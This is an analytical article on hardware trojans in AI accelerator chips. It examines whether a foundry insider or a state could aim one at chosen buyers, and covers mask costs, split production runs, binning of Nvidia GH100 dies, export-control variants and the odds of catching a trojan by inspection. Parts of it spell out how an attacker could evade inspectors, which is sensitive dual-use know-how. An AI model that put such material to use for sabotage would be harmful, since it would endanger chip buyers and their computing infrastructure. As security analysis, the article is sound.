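# Selective and fleet-wide hardware trojans in AI chips: can an attacker choose its victims?

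## What is a hardware trojan, and what would it mean to aim one?

A hardware trojan is a deliberate hidden change to a chip's circuit. Concern about trojans has grown with outsourcing, as most companies that design advanced chips own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Someone inside the foundry, or with power over it, could in principle add circuitry that the designer never drew. Foundries make AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which are processors built for the enormous numbers of multiplications and additions that AI models require. The same production lines supply customers in many countries, some of them rivals, so an attacker who tampers with chips there has to consider who will receive them.

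A trojan has two parts. The trigger is the condition that makes it act, and the payload is what it does then. Suppose a manufacturer of hotel safes adds a hidden part to the lock. Each safe works normally with the guest's own code, but the door also opens if anyone types 4491 twice in a row. Typing that sequence is the trigger, and the door opening is the payload. A hotel that tries a few hundred codes before buying will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

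Chips have the same weakness on a much larger scale. In *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits*, a white paper from the chipmaker Intel, Areno (2020) notes that people usually cannot test a component with every possible input. If a trojan responds to one particular pattern of 64 ones and zeros, a tester trying a billion patterns every second would need about 585 years to get through all 18 billion billion or so.

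*A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors* (Sahu, 2024), written for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, lists four broad kinds of payload: a trojan can stop the chip, change what it computes, leak information or degrade its performance. For accelerators, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) mentions corrupting AI models, planting backdoors in them and extracting information. Trojans differ from ordinary defects because they are deliberate. Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in processors from Intel and other makers, let programs read memory that should have been closed to them, but they were not trojans because they came from design choices meant to make the processors faster.

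### From design to data center

Nvidia's engineers design a data center GPU with specialised software, most of which comes from outside the company. Sahu estimates that three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, hold about 70% of the market for this software. Designers also commonly license ready-made circuit blocks from other firms. At this stage the engineers know what sort of customer they are designing for, but they can't know who will get a given chip because none have been made yet.

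The finished design then goes to a foundry. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names two, TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. The design is turned into photomasks, the stencils that print each layer of the circuit onto silicon wafers. Each wafer holds many dies, each the piece of silicon for one chip, and the masks print the same pattern on all of them. The foundry knows whose design it is making and how many wafers the designer has ordered, but much less about where the chips will end up. TSMC told its shareholders that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the final products. According to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025), AI silicon from the company had already reached Huawei, a Chinese firm under US sanctions, through intermediaries.

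After fabrication, workers test the dies and sort them by quality, a step known as binning, which makes it even harder to predict which customer will get a given die. Packaging then joins the processor to stacks of memory, which Nvidia buys from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the final products. A particular chip can probably first be linked to a likely customer around this stage, because a firm that builds servers to order knows who placed the order.

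Even that may not be the final user. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note in its accounts, distinguishes direct customers, such as server makers, distributors and system integrators, from the indirect customers who buy through them. For fiscal 2026 the company estimated that 76% of its data center revenue from customers with headquarters in Taiwan ultimately came from end customers in the United States and Europe. Even with its own sales records, Nvidia has to infer where part of its output goes. It has begun to learn more after delivery, but by then the circuit has long been fixed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that specialist cloud companies outside the US must now use Nvidia's software to prove where their GPUs are.

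The basic difficulty in aiming a trojan is that the people who can change a chip's circuit mostly don't know where the chip is going. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, holds that an attacker can insert a trojan only before the chip is packaged, during design, integration of outside circuit blocks, or manufacturing. The buyer usually becomes known later.

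Predicting a chip's owner is hardest for merchant chips, which go to many buyers. Custom chips, which one company orders for its own data centers, as Google does with its TPUs, have a fairly predictable first owner from the start. An attacker could also choose the victims after the tampering is done. Sahu describes an attacker who replaces legitimate dies with malicious ones during packaging, and Areno lists replacing components among the attacks possible at the testing stage. Someone would still have to make the altered dies at a foundry, but an accomplice further down the supply chain could decide who gets them.

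### Two ways to aim

The maker of hotel safes could attack one hotel in two ways. He could fit the hidden part only in the safes he expects to ship there, or fit it in every safe he sells and use the secret code only in that hotel.

An attacker has the same choice with chips. A selective implant is a trojan placed only in chips meant for chosen victims, so the attacker aims it by choosing which chips carry it. A fleet-wide implant goes into every copy of a design, so the attacker can aim it only through the trigger, which must occur in the victim's machines and not in other people's. An attacker can also combine the two by putting a trojan in some of the chips and using a trigger that only some of those will encounter.

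Two measures help compare these plans. Coverage is the share of the target's computing power that carries the trojan. Spillover is the share of trojan-carrying chips that end up with anyone other than the target. If the target has *t* equally powerful chips, and the attacker alters *m* chips of which *h* reach the target, coverage is *h*/*t* and spillover is (*m* − *h*)/*m*.

Suppose a factory makes ten identical chips. Four go to the target, which has no others, and six go to other buyers.

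| Chips that carry the trojan | Carriers that reach the target | Coverage | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 4 | 100% | 60% |
| Four that the attacker believes are bound for the target, one of them wrongly | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| Four picked at random | 1.6 on average | 40% on average | 60% on average |

The attacker in the last row alters only some chips and has no idea where they are going. This gives the same average spillover as altering every chip, but loses more than half of the coverage. The attacker does benefit from having fewer altered chips go astray (2.4 on average instead of six), which leaves fewer for a stranger to discover. Tampering with a subset counts as aiming only to the extent that the attacker's guesses about destination are better than chance.

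The coverage an attacker needs depends on the payload. An attacker who wants to steal a secret might need only a few chips carrying the trojan in the right place, but one who wants to shut down a country's AI clusters needs the trojan in nearly all of their chips. Coverage is measured against the target's whole stock of computing power, so if the target in the example got half of its computing from another maker's chips, even the fleet-wide implant would cover only 50%.

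Spillover measures where the carriers go, regardless of whether they do harm. A good trigger might let the six stray chips work normally for their whole lives, but it would not change the ten-chip figures. The stray chips would still be physical evidence, held by people with good reason to examine them. Some of those people may be the attacker's allies. Blowback is harm from the trojan to the attacker's own side or its allies. Whether spillover leads to blowback depends on who the other buyers are and how reliably the trigger spares them.

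### Who could do it

The least powerful attacker is an insider at the foundry, acting alone or with a few others. Areno treats insiders as a threat at every stage of a chip's life, but Sahu reports a general view that inserting a backdoor in the masks or wafers is less feasible, because the attacker needs access to many separate processes.

A state that can coerce a foundry or a designer is in a much better position, because it can in principle demand help from whole departments, and perhaps the shipping records too. Sahu allows for this case when discussing vendors that a government compels to build in a backdoor.

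The remaining possibility is that a state has infiltrated either company without management's knowledge. Moving production to a friendly country does not rule this out. Matthew Hicks of Virginia Tech, who has built trojans in his laboratory, pointed out in *Chip Backdoors*, a 2022 Semiconductor Engineering article, that spies could also work at a foundry in the United States.

The threat depends on which companies the attacker controls. Rekhi and colleagues rate the threat of trojan insertion at 10 when the designer, integrator and manufacturer all collude. The rating falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. These numbers only rank the cases by severity, but the reasoning behind them is plausible. A designer knows the circuit in detail and can pick a trigger that almost never occurs by accident. A manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout, where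 it is easier to detect. Hicks also considers the design stage easier to attack.

A change made in the design goes into every copy by default, however, so the designer's advantage suits a fleet-wide implant. A selective implant requires treating some copies differently from others, so the attacker needs influence over manufacturing or a later stage.

Research on attacks through the foundry often assumes a trustworthy designer. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) assumes that an untrusted foundry or supplier of circuit blocks tampers with the accelerator before fabrication, and that the designer tests the finished chips before selling them. Nvidia, however, uses subcontractors for testing, assembly and packaging, according to its annual report. Areno counts falsified test results among the known forms of attack, so a final test is a check on the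 foundry only if the testers are independent of whoever did the tampering.

### No confirmed case

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a trojan inserted at a foundry in any AI accelerator. Evidence for other chips is also scarce. Sahu found two public cases worth discussing, and neither is conclusive. Researchers at Cambridge University discovered a backdoor in the silicon of the ProASIC3, a programmable chip with military and industrial uses, but it is unclear whether the manufacturer or someone else in the supply chain put it there. In 2018 Bloomberg alleged that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to server motherboards from the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied this, and later investigations did not support the allegation. In any case, it concerned an extra part on a circuit board, which someone can add after the processor is finished.

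Sahu offers four reasons for the lack of confirmed cases. A well-made backdoor is extremely hard to find. Planting one is expensive and risky for the attacker. An attacker can disguise a backdoor as an ordinary bug, so finding it doesn't prove intent. Chip companies are also reluctant to disclose backdoors, partly because a hardware flaw may be impossible to patch.

Recent work supports the claim about detection. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, generated trojan-like patterns in circuit designs of realistic industrial size and ran representative machine-learning detectors on them, but the detectors failed. The researchers built these patterns to be difficult to detect, so the result does not give a detection rate for real trojans. The result also applies only to design files. A trojan added at the foundry would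 not appear in the designer's files, so finding it would mean examining or testing the chips.

Sahu's survey dates from May 2024, and the situation seems not to have changed since. *HAMLOCK* (2025), which proposes an attack combining altered hardware with an altered AI model, concedes that incidents in deep-learning accelerators have not been widely observed. Osborne's article on threats to AI hardware, *AI's hidden attack surface* (November 30, 2026), bases its case on GPU memory exploits, firmware bypasses and counterfeit chips. These are real problems, but none of them is a foundry trojan. In one memory experiment, researchers at the University of Toronto cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in a GPU's memory, which suggests that a trojan's payload would have to do very little.

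The lack of publicly known cases is hard to interpret. Cases may exist but stay hidden because trojans are hard to detect and companies keep quiet about them, or there may be few cases because trojans are expensive and risky to plant. The public record would look the same either way. Sahu grants that the lack of known cases might even be a sign that testing and existing security measures work.

Sahu goes further and argues, based on cost and risk, that attackers are more likely to use backdoors selectively, against high-value targets, than to spread them through the supply chain and invite exposure. This seems right about what an attacker would prefer. Whether an attacker at a foundry could act on that preference depends first on whether a process that prints the same pattern on every die can be made to produce two kinds of chip.

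## Can a factory tamper with only some copies of a chip?

In principle it can, but it would need more than one set of photomasks. A lithography machine projects a mask's pattern onto one patch of the wafer, then moves to the next patch and repeats. The largest patch that current machines print measures 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². The die of Nvidia's H100 is 814 mm², so a mask for a chip of that size has room for only one copy of the pattern, and every die on every wafer comes from that copy. Aki Fujimura, who runs the mask software company D2S, says of small flaws in Semiconductor Engineering's panel discussion *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?* that any variation on a mask recurs on every wafer. A trojan drawn into the mask would recur in the same way.

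To tamper with only some copies of a chip, the factory needs a second version of at least one mask. Someone then has to expose the chosen wafers with the altered mask and the rest with the clean one. Factories move wafers in lots, commonly of 25, so the lot is the natural unit to target, though targeting a single wafer is also possible. An attacker could also swap the masks partway through production, which would separate the altered chips from the clean ones by production date.

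### The price of a second mask

A leading-edge chip has more than 60 patterned layers, each with its own mask. The 2022 SemiAnalysis article *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* puts the cost of a full mask set at more than $10 million for the 7 nm manufacturing generation and close to $40 million for the newer 3 nm generation. Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant on the Semiconductor Engineering panel, cites an estimate of $10 million to $20 million for a complex design. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) puts the cost in the tens of millions of dollars.

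The attacker would not need a full set of masks, though. SemiAnalysis notes that a designer who corrects a chip replaces only some of them, and the same should hold for a small malicious change. In a 2017 cost model, EUV Litho, which organizes lithography workshops, assumed $500,000 for an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) mask, the most expensive kind, and $165,000 or less for older kinds. Those prices are out of date, but even at double the price, three EUV masks would cost $3 million. That would hardly deter a state, though it would deter a thief who expected a modest gain.

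A second mask need not look suspicious either. Ezequiel Russell of the memory maker Micron says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change* that the company keeps duplicate EUV masks so that its machines can keep running while staff clean or inspect the originals. Designers also revise masks at a late stage. In August 2024 Nvidia disclosed that it had changed a mask for its Blackwell GPU to raise the share of working dies (Fortune, 2024). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the chip's functions had not needed to change (Fierce Sensors). Nvidia had already sent samples to customers, so two versions of Blackwell silicon probably existed outside the factory for a while. But Nvidia had ordered that change and knew what to look for in the new chips. A foundry making a secret second version would have to hide it from the designer.

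### How many people would have to help?

Nobody seems to have published a count of the people needed to tamper with only some copies of a chip. There is better evidence on altering every copy, which is simpler and may take only one person.

In *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, Perez and Pagliarini (2021) designed a test chip with four encryption cores. Then, acting as a rogue foundry employee who has only the finished layout, they added a trojan to each core. The trojan leaks the core's secret key through small changes in power consumption. The computer work took 1 hour and 11 minutes, not counting the time a person would need to find the right place in the layout. A foundry made the chips, and the leak worked on all 25 samples.

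The experiment is now mainly of historical interest as a guide to AI chips. It used a 65 nm process, while the dies of AMD's MI455X accelerator are made on 2 nm and 3 nm processes. The MI455X also has 320 billion transistors across 12 logic dies, according to Wong and colleagues, so navigating its layout would be a different task. Perez and Pagliarini expect the insertion step to take no longer on a large chip. The analysis before insertion does take longer on a larger circuit, and an attacker in a hurry would have to do it more crudely, with some loss of stealth or reliability.

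The two researchers' imagined conspiracy needed only one person because they made no attempt to spare any copies. Once an altered file has entered the normal process, the mask makers and machine operators unknowingly do the rest. In a split run, someone also has to keep two versions of the layout in circulation, get masks made from both, and direct wafers to the right masks. That seems to require access to at least three parts of the business (layout preparation, mask making and production control), though one insider who controls the right software might reach more than one of them. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) covers only changes that one person can make in a design file, because attacks that alter the masks or the processing often need more collusion.

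The altered mask would also have to pass routine checks. Levinson thinks that a mask for an 800 mm² GPU probably needs a thin protective film. Fujimura says that such films may last only about a week on EUV machines, and that staff have to inspect the mask again after each film replacement. Each inspection could reveal that the pattern differs from the one on file, unless the attacker has altered the file too.

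### The paper trail

Modern chip factories keep detailed records of each wafer. *Semiconductor Fabs II*, a forum post about how they operate, says that each new lot gets a lot number and a device name, and then a program called the manufacturing execution system takes over. A patent on USPTO.report describes a database that links each mask to the machine and the wafers on which the factory used it. If a foundry keeps such records, a split run would leave a list of the wafers that were made using the second mask, and the attacker would have to falsify that list or hope that nobody reads it.

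That hope may not be foolish. *Semiconductor Fabs III*, from the same series, estimates that a factory with 1,000 machines collects about 1,000 terabytes of sensor data a year, and adds that nobody will look at much of it. Factories also have honest reasons to treat some wafers differently. *Advanced MES Capabilities for Semiconductor* (2024), from Critical Manufacturing, which sells manufacturing execution systems (MES), lists managing experiments, masks and wafer sorting among the functions a factory needs. An instruction to process three lots differently could therefore pass for an ordinary experiment unless someone checked who had requested it.

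The attacker would need the same records to know which finished dies carry the trojan and direct them to particular victims.

### The bank-card case

*Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Ashok, Turner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a foundry that makes a batch of at least 100 chips for cards that a bank's customers use to log in. Someone at the foundry uses a separate mask to put a trojan in a small subset of the chips. If the bank takes a few chips apart, it will probably find only clean ones, but even a few compromised cards could be lucrative. Ashok and colleagues argue that a foundry might do this whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost of the extra masks. They add that the foundry need not track which chips it has altered, because the attack could later start automatically in all the altered chips.

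This threat model describes what an attacker might do, not something that happened. The case is unusually easy for the attacker because all the cards go to one bank, so every altered chip reaches the intended victim, whichever lot it came from. Something similar would apply to a custom AI chip. With a merchant GPU, which is sold to many customers, an attacker who altered a few lots and lost track of them would be no more likely to reach a chosen victim than one who picked chips at random.

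### Tampering without a mask

Lots also differ in ways unrelated to masks, since they pass through the factory at different times and are processed with different batches of chemicals. An attacker might try tampering with the chemicals instead, and an accident at TSMC gives some idea of which chips that would damage.

On January 19, 2019, TSMC discovered that a batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes up the mask's pattern, had contaminated wafers on the 12 and 16 nm lines at its Fab 14B. It noticed the fault only when too few of the dies worked, and traced it to a component that the chemical supplier had treated abnormally, which created a foreign polymer (TSMC, 2019). The company scrapped more wafers than it had first planned and expected to lose about $550 million of revenue that quarter, but it also expected to make up the scrapped wafers in the next one. Its annual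 report recorded an estimated loss of NT$3.4 billion, or roughly $110 million, although accounts of the incident sometimes treat the $550 million as the damage.

TSMC referred to "affected customers" without naming them. Shilov (2019), in *TSMC's Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident*, relays media reports that they included Nvidia, MediaTek (a Taiwanese chip designer) and HiSilicon (Huawei's chip design arm). He also mentions reports of 10,000 to 30,000 ruined wafers. TSMC confirmed neither the names nor the numbers. If the names are right, one bad batch of photoresist affected both an American company and a Chinese one.

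This was an accident, and a contaminated chemical can't add a circuit that waits for a trigger. But the case shows how sabotage can spread beyond its target. Tampering with a mask affects only the customer's design it was made for, while photoresist goes onto whatever wafers are on the line. A saboteur who worked through shared materials could choose the factory and the week, but would have little control over whose chips were damaged. He would also risk early discovery, since the factory watches its yield closely.

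### What selectivity gains against inspectors

Tampering with only part of a production run is more trouble for the attacker, but it makes the trojan harder to detect. The surest way to check a chip against its design is to strip it down and photograph each layer, which destroys the chip. A buyer can therefore check only a sample, which may miss a trojan that only a few chips carry.

The odds follow from counting. Suppose that a run contains *n* chips, of which *a* carry the trojan, and that an inspector picks *t* of them at random. Write C(*n*, *t*) for the number of different samples of size *t* that he could draw. Of these, C(*n* − *a*, *t*) consist entirely of clean chips. All samples are equally likely, so the chance of missing the trojan is the second number divided by the first, and the chance of catching it is

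*P* = 1 − C(*n* − *a*, *t*) / C(*n*, *t*).

Suppose an inspector picks two of ten chips at random and destroys them to look for a trojan. If four of the ten carry it, 15 of the 45 possible pairs are clean, so he has about a 67% chance of finding it. If only one chip carries it, 36 of the pairs are clean and his chance falls to 20%.

Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015), in *TPAD*, apply this reasoning to larger batches, assuming that inspection always recognizes a trojan. With 50 altered chips among 100,000, they write, the inspector must destroy 8% of the batch for a 99% chance of finding one. With 5 among 10,000 the figure is 58%, although the altered share is the same 0.05%. Both figures are slightly too low. The formula gives about 9% and 60%, while destroying 8% and 58% would give a detection probability between 98% and 99%. The correction doesn't change their conclusion that destructive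 sampling is hopeless against a handful of altered chips. If there is only one, the inspector has to destroy 99% of the batch for a 99% chance of finding it.

AI chips are so large that few fit on a wafer, which changes the numbers. A standard 300 mm wafer has the area of nearly 87 dies of 814 mm², but the round edge wastes some of it, so only about 63 fit. A lot of 25 wafers therefore holds about 1,575 dies. The table shows how many dies an inspector would have to destroy in a run of 100,000, on the generous assumption that every die works.

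| Dies that carry the trojan | Share of the run | Random samples for a 99% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| One wafer (63) | 0.06% | about 7,050 |
| One lot (1,575) | 1.6% | about 290 |
| Ten lots (15,750) | 16% | 27 |
| Four dies in ten (40,000) | 40% | 10 |
| All | 100% | 1 |

An attacker who wants to compromise a large share of a big customer's chips ends up toward the bottom of the table, where a modest inspection would catch him. If he needs only a few chips in a particular data center, he can stay near the top, where the same inspection is more likely to miss them.

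The table also assumes random sampling from the whole run, but an inspector could need fewer chips by sampling from every lot, because each mask and wafer carries many dies and altered dies therefore come in groups. A run of 100,000 dies fills about 64 lots, so taking one die from each would be certain to include one from a fully altered lot, and would need 64 chips instead of 290. The inspector would have to know which lot each die came from, and that information originally comes from the foundry. Sampling only the first lot to arrive would be much less effective. Ten chips from that lot would have about a 1 in 64 chance of coming from the altered lot, while ten chips drawn at random from the whole run would have a 15% chance of including one from it.

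A large buyer can afford to destroy 290 chips out of 100,000, but the laboratory work is harder. Perez and Pagliarini think that this kind of inspection would probably have exposed their trojan, but they describe it as extremely time-consuming and say that the industry does not do it routinely. If nobody takes any chips apart, *t* and *P* are both zero whether the attacker has altered one wafer or all of them, so selectivity helps conceal a trojan only when someone is inspecting the chips.

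### Can the inspector recognize what he is looking at?

All these figures assume, as Wu and colleagues state, that an inspector who opens an altered chip will see the alteration. Dorschel and colleagues tested that assumption. Designers build digital circuits out of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation. The researchers used electron microscope images of four chips, made on 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes, to look for pairs of cells that do different things but look the same. They compared the positions of the tiny vertical connections visible in each cell.

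The researchers found five pairs of cells at 28 nm that their method could not tell apart. The 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one such pair each, and the 65 nm chip had none. Many of the pairs were logical opposites, with one cell giving a 1 where the other gives a 0. The researchers altered the layout of a small processor, without manufacturing it, and confirmed that two swaps at 28 nm were enough to disable its protection of privileged memory. Puschner and colleagues, who studied the same images in 2023, had also missed altered cells only at 28 nm.

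The evidence that recognition gets worse on newer processes is suggestive but limited. It comes from four chips with one cell library each, and the count does not rise steadily from 90 nm down. Nearly all of the effect comes from the 28 nm chip, which is several generations older than any current AI accelerator. Dorschel and colleagues also note that the cells are indistinguishable only in these images. More sensitive microscopy might separate some of them, at considerable expense, and electrical tests might too. Anyone with the library can find the risky pairs in advance, so a careful designer could avoid them.

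Taking more samples would not make up for poor recognition, because a cell that looks like its opposite does so in every copy. An inspector who overlooked the trojan in one chip would overlook it in all of them. If he instead overlooked altered chips at random, half of the time, he could regain his 99% chance of finding one altered lot by doubling his sample to about 580.

Other methods leave the chip usable, so a buyer could in principle apply them to every copy. Ashok and colleagues used a microscope with a diamond sensor to map the magnetic fields above a programmable chip, which they set up with and without trojans. Their software grouped the images without labels showing which had trojans, and it worked for trojans whose trigger took up as little as 0.5% of the logic. That is still very large for an accelerator, since 0.5% of the MI455X's transistors would be 1.6 billion. The researchers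 also had to open the chip's package first.

The approach does point to a weakness of selective tampering. Ashok and colleagues observe that a buyer who distrusts a foundry has no chip known to be clean to compare the others with. A fleet-wide implant leaves only one group of chips, but if the attacker has altered only some lots, the clean and altered chips may show up as two groups, even though nobody knows at first which is which.

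An attacker whose trojan is invisible to inspectors therefore has little reason to hide it by confining it to a few lots, and doing so might even expose it. His only other reason to split the run would be to choose who gets the altered chips, which he can do only if he knows which lots are going to the target.

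## Does the factory know which chips the target will get?

While a merchant chip's wafers are still on the production line, the factory usually doesn't know who will get the chips. At that stage, a die hasn't been assigned to a specific product, let alone a buyer. A foundry insider who has altered three lots of an Nvidia GPU therefore has to guess what Nvidia will do with them.

### How a die gets its name

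Binning begins while the dies are still joined together on the wafer. A machine lowers fine needles onto each die's contacts, runs test patterns through it, and records which parts work and where the die sits on the wafer. Large dies often have faults, so designers include more copies of the repeated blocks than the finished product needs. The faulty copies can then be switched off, usually by blowing fuses, which are tiny switches in the silicon that can't be reset.

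A saw then cuts the wafer into dies, and those that passed the first tests go into packages with their memory. A second round of tests, at full speed and operating temperature, helps decide which product each package will become. Finally, a manufacturer mounts the package on a board and loads its firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip and can impose further limits. The order of these steps varies between companies, and Nvidia discloses little about its own process.

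| Stage | What it settles | Who controls it | Clue to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks and wafers | The circuit, including any trojan | Nvidia designs, TSMC manufactures | The designer's name |
| Wafer test | Which blocks work | TSMC or a contractor, using Nvidia's tests | None |
| Fuses | Which blocks stay off for good | Nvidia sets the rules, the tester applies them | Sometimes the export market |
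| Packaging | How much memory the chip has | Nvidia orders, TSMC or a contractor assembles | Sometimes the export market |
| Board and firmware | Type of server, further limits | Nvidia and the server makers | Often a particular order |
| Allocation | The first buyer | Nvidia, then its distributors | The buyer's name |

A foundry trojan belongs to the first row, and the buyer's name appears only in the last two.

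### One die, several products

Nvidia's GH100 die shows how much a finished product can differ from the full circuit design. According to Nvidia (2022), the full design has 144 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that do most of the calculating, but no H100 uses all of them. The SXM5 version, for large AI servers, has 132 active blocks, and the PCIe card has 114. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, says a die that can't run 132 blocks reliably can still become a PCIe card. Nvidia lists the PCIe card as having "7 or 8" of the die's eight larger clusters, so two cards with the same name can have different parts of the silicon switched off.

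Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, says the later H200 differs from the H100 mainly in having more memory. *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, a set of technical slides, lists 132 active blocks for the H200, the same number as for the SXM5 version of the H100.

Nvidia made the H800 and the H20 in response to US export controls. Data Center Dynamics reported that Nvidia cut the speed of the H800's links to other GPUs by about half. The chip was otherwise close to an SXM5 H100. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a model on H800s, and its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 132 active blocks for the chip. Nvidia's product documentation lists 80 GB of memory. The H20 also uses the GH100 die, according to Wccftech (2023).

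| Product | Active blocks | Memory | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM5 | 132 | 80 GB | General |
| H100 PCIe | 114 | 80 GB | General |
| H200 | 132 | 141 GB | General, and China under license |
| H800 | 132 | 80 GB | China |
| H20 | 78 | 96 GB | China |

The figure of 78 is less certain than those for the H100. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, takes it from an entry in the database of Geekbench, a program that measures processor speed, and adds that Nvidia never disclosed the number. The missing blocks can't be the only restriction. Nvidia's preliminary rating for the SXM5 version of the H100 was 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit matrix calculations. At the same rate per block, 78 blocks should manage about 590 trillion, but the H20 is rated at 148 trillion. Nvidia must also have slowed the matrix circuits in the active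 blocks to about a quarter of their normal rate, by some means it hasn't described.

Faults alone would almost never produce an H20. Suppose, pessimistically, that each of the 72 pairs of blocks has a 5% chance of being faulty, independently of the others. About 93% of dies would then have at least the 66 good pairs that the SXM5 version needs, and nearly all the rest would have at least the 57 that the PCIe card needs. Almost no die would have as few as 39 good pairs. The H20 also needs more working cache, the fast memory on the die itself, than the H100 does. Mujtaba lists 60 MB for the H20, which is the full amount in Nvidia's design, while the H100 uses only 50 MB. So Nvidia was probably switching off working blocks in good dies, and could have sold many of the same dies as H100s.

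When the masks are in use, a foundry insider can't know which product a chip will become, because that depends on where the random faults will fall and how many chips of each kind Nvidia will want weeks or months later.

Binning can also disable a trojan by accident. If someone hid one in a single pair of blocks, and the pairs to switch off were chosen at random, the trojan's pair would be switched off in 6 of 72 cases (8%) for the SXM5 version, 15 of 72 (21%) for the PCIe card and 33 of 72 (46%) for the H20, the product made for China. A trojan in circuitry that every product uses would avoid this problem.

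### Is an H20 a chip for China?

The foundry would know that the H20 as a product was for China, but whether it could tell that a particular wafer was for China depends on whether the H20 had its own masks. If Nvidia had ordered a separate version of the circuit, the foundry would have known from the start that the wafers made with it were for China.

The timing suggests that the factory didn't know which dies would become H20s, Nvidia's chip for China. The US published its revised rules in October 2023. On November 9, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia already had H20 samples and would begin mass production within a month. Processing an advanced wafer takes months, so the dies in those samples were almost certainly in production or finished before the rules came out. Nvidia may have anticipated the rules, but Tom's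 Hardware's *Nvidia readies cut-down HGX H20 GPU for China* also describes the chip as cut-down H100 silicon. Nvidia has not confirmed that the masks were identical, but it had little reason to pay for new ones when it could limit the existing die after manufacture.

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of the spillover if an insider had altered GH100 dies blindly in 2024. Epoch cites an analysts' estimate that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s that year. Epoch's revenue and price estimates for nearly the same period imply about 2.9 million H100s and H200s. So about one GH100 die in four became an H20, and an attacker who wanted only the H20's buyers would have had a spillover of roughly 75%.

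An attacker could have chosen his targets much more accurately at the packaging stage. Patel and colleagues note that the H20 uses CoWoS, TSMC's method of joining a processor to its memory. If a company both makes the dies and packages them, its staff can see which packages will be H20s. An attacker with accomplices in both places could have kept a stock of altered dies and put them only into those packages. He would still have needed the second mask and falsified records that a split production run requires, but he would not have had to guess what Nvidia would do with each lot. By choosing H20s, he could have targeted a country, though not a particular company in it.

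### How long each marker lasted

Such an attacker would have had to work quickly. When the US blocked the A100 and H100 in October 2022, Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800. Quartz recounts that the updated controls of October 2023 banned those too. They had been on sale for about a year. During that time an H800 was a fairly good sign of a Chinese buyer, and Nvidia confirmed that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using them.

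The H20 followed in February 2024. The US halted its export 14 months later, in April 2025, leaving Nvidia with a $5.5 billion write-down, and reversed the decision three months after that, according to Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. An attacker who had directed altered dies into H20s early that spring might have had them stuck in a warehouse.

The next chip to go to China was the H200, which Nvidia sells around the world, rather than a variant made for China. In January 2026 the US began to consider applications to export it case by case, with a 25% tariff collected by having the chips pass through the United States on the way. A chip for a Chinese buyer therefore had the same fuses and packaging as one for an American buyer, and differed only in its paperwork.

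Export licenses were also a poor guide to where chips would end up. *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes House records that list licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but mark the chips as approved, not shipped. In mid-July, a senior US official told Congress that H200 exports to China had been minimal so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first sizable deliveries came later in the summer. Even then, most of each Chinese company's allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips apiece, had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026), so a license could name the right company but the wrong country for where the chip would run.

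Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17, 2026 that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China. The Hopper generation includes the H100, H200 and H20. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed products there in the quarter that ended on October 25. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries Reuters' account, adds that she gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing had also been restricting imports, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

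As of early December 2026, the US government doesn't appear to have withdrawn its licensing policy for the H200, under which it had approved ten Chinese companies as buyers. But Nvidia isn't shipping the H200 to China or, judging by Kress's wording, the H20. Its newer Grace Blackwell chips remain under an export ban, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

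An attacker who had altered H200 dies for the Chinese market would have had to predict changes in American and Chinese policy and a decision by Nvidia, all of which came after the wafers were finished. If the altered dies were among the 600,000 in Hong Kong, none of them would have reached the mainland yet.

### Where half a percent of GeForce cards went

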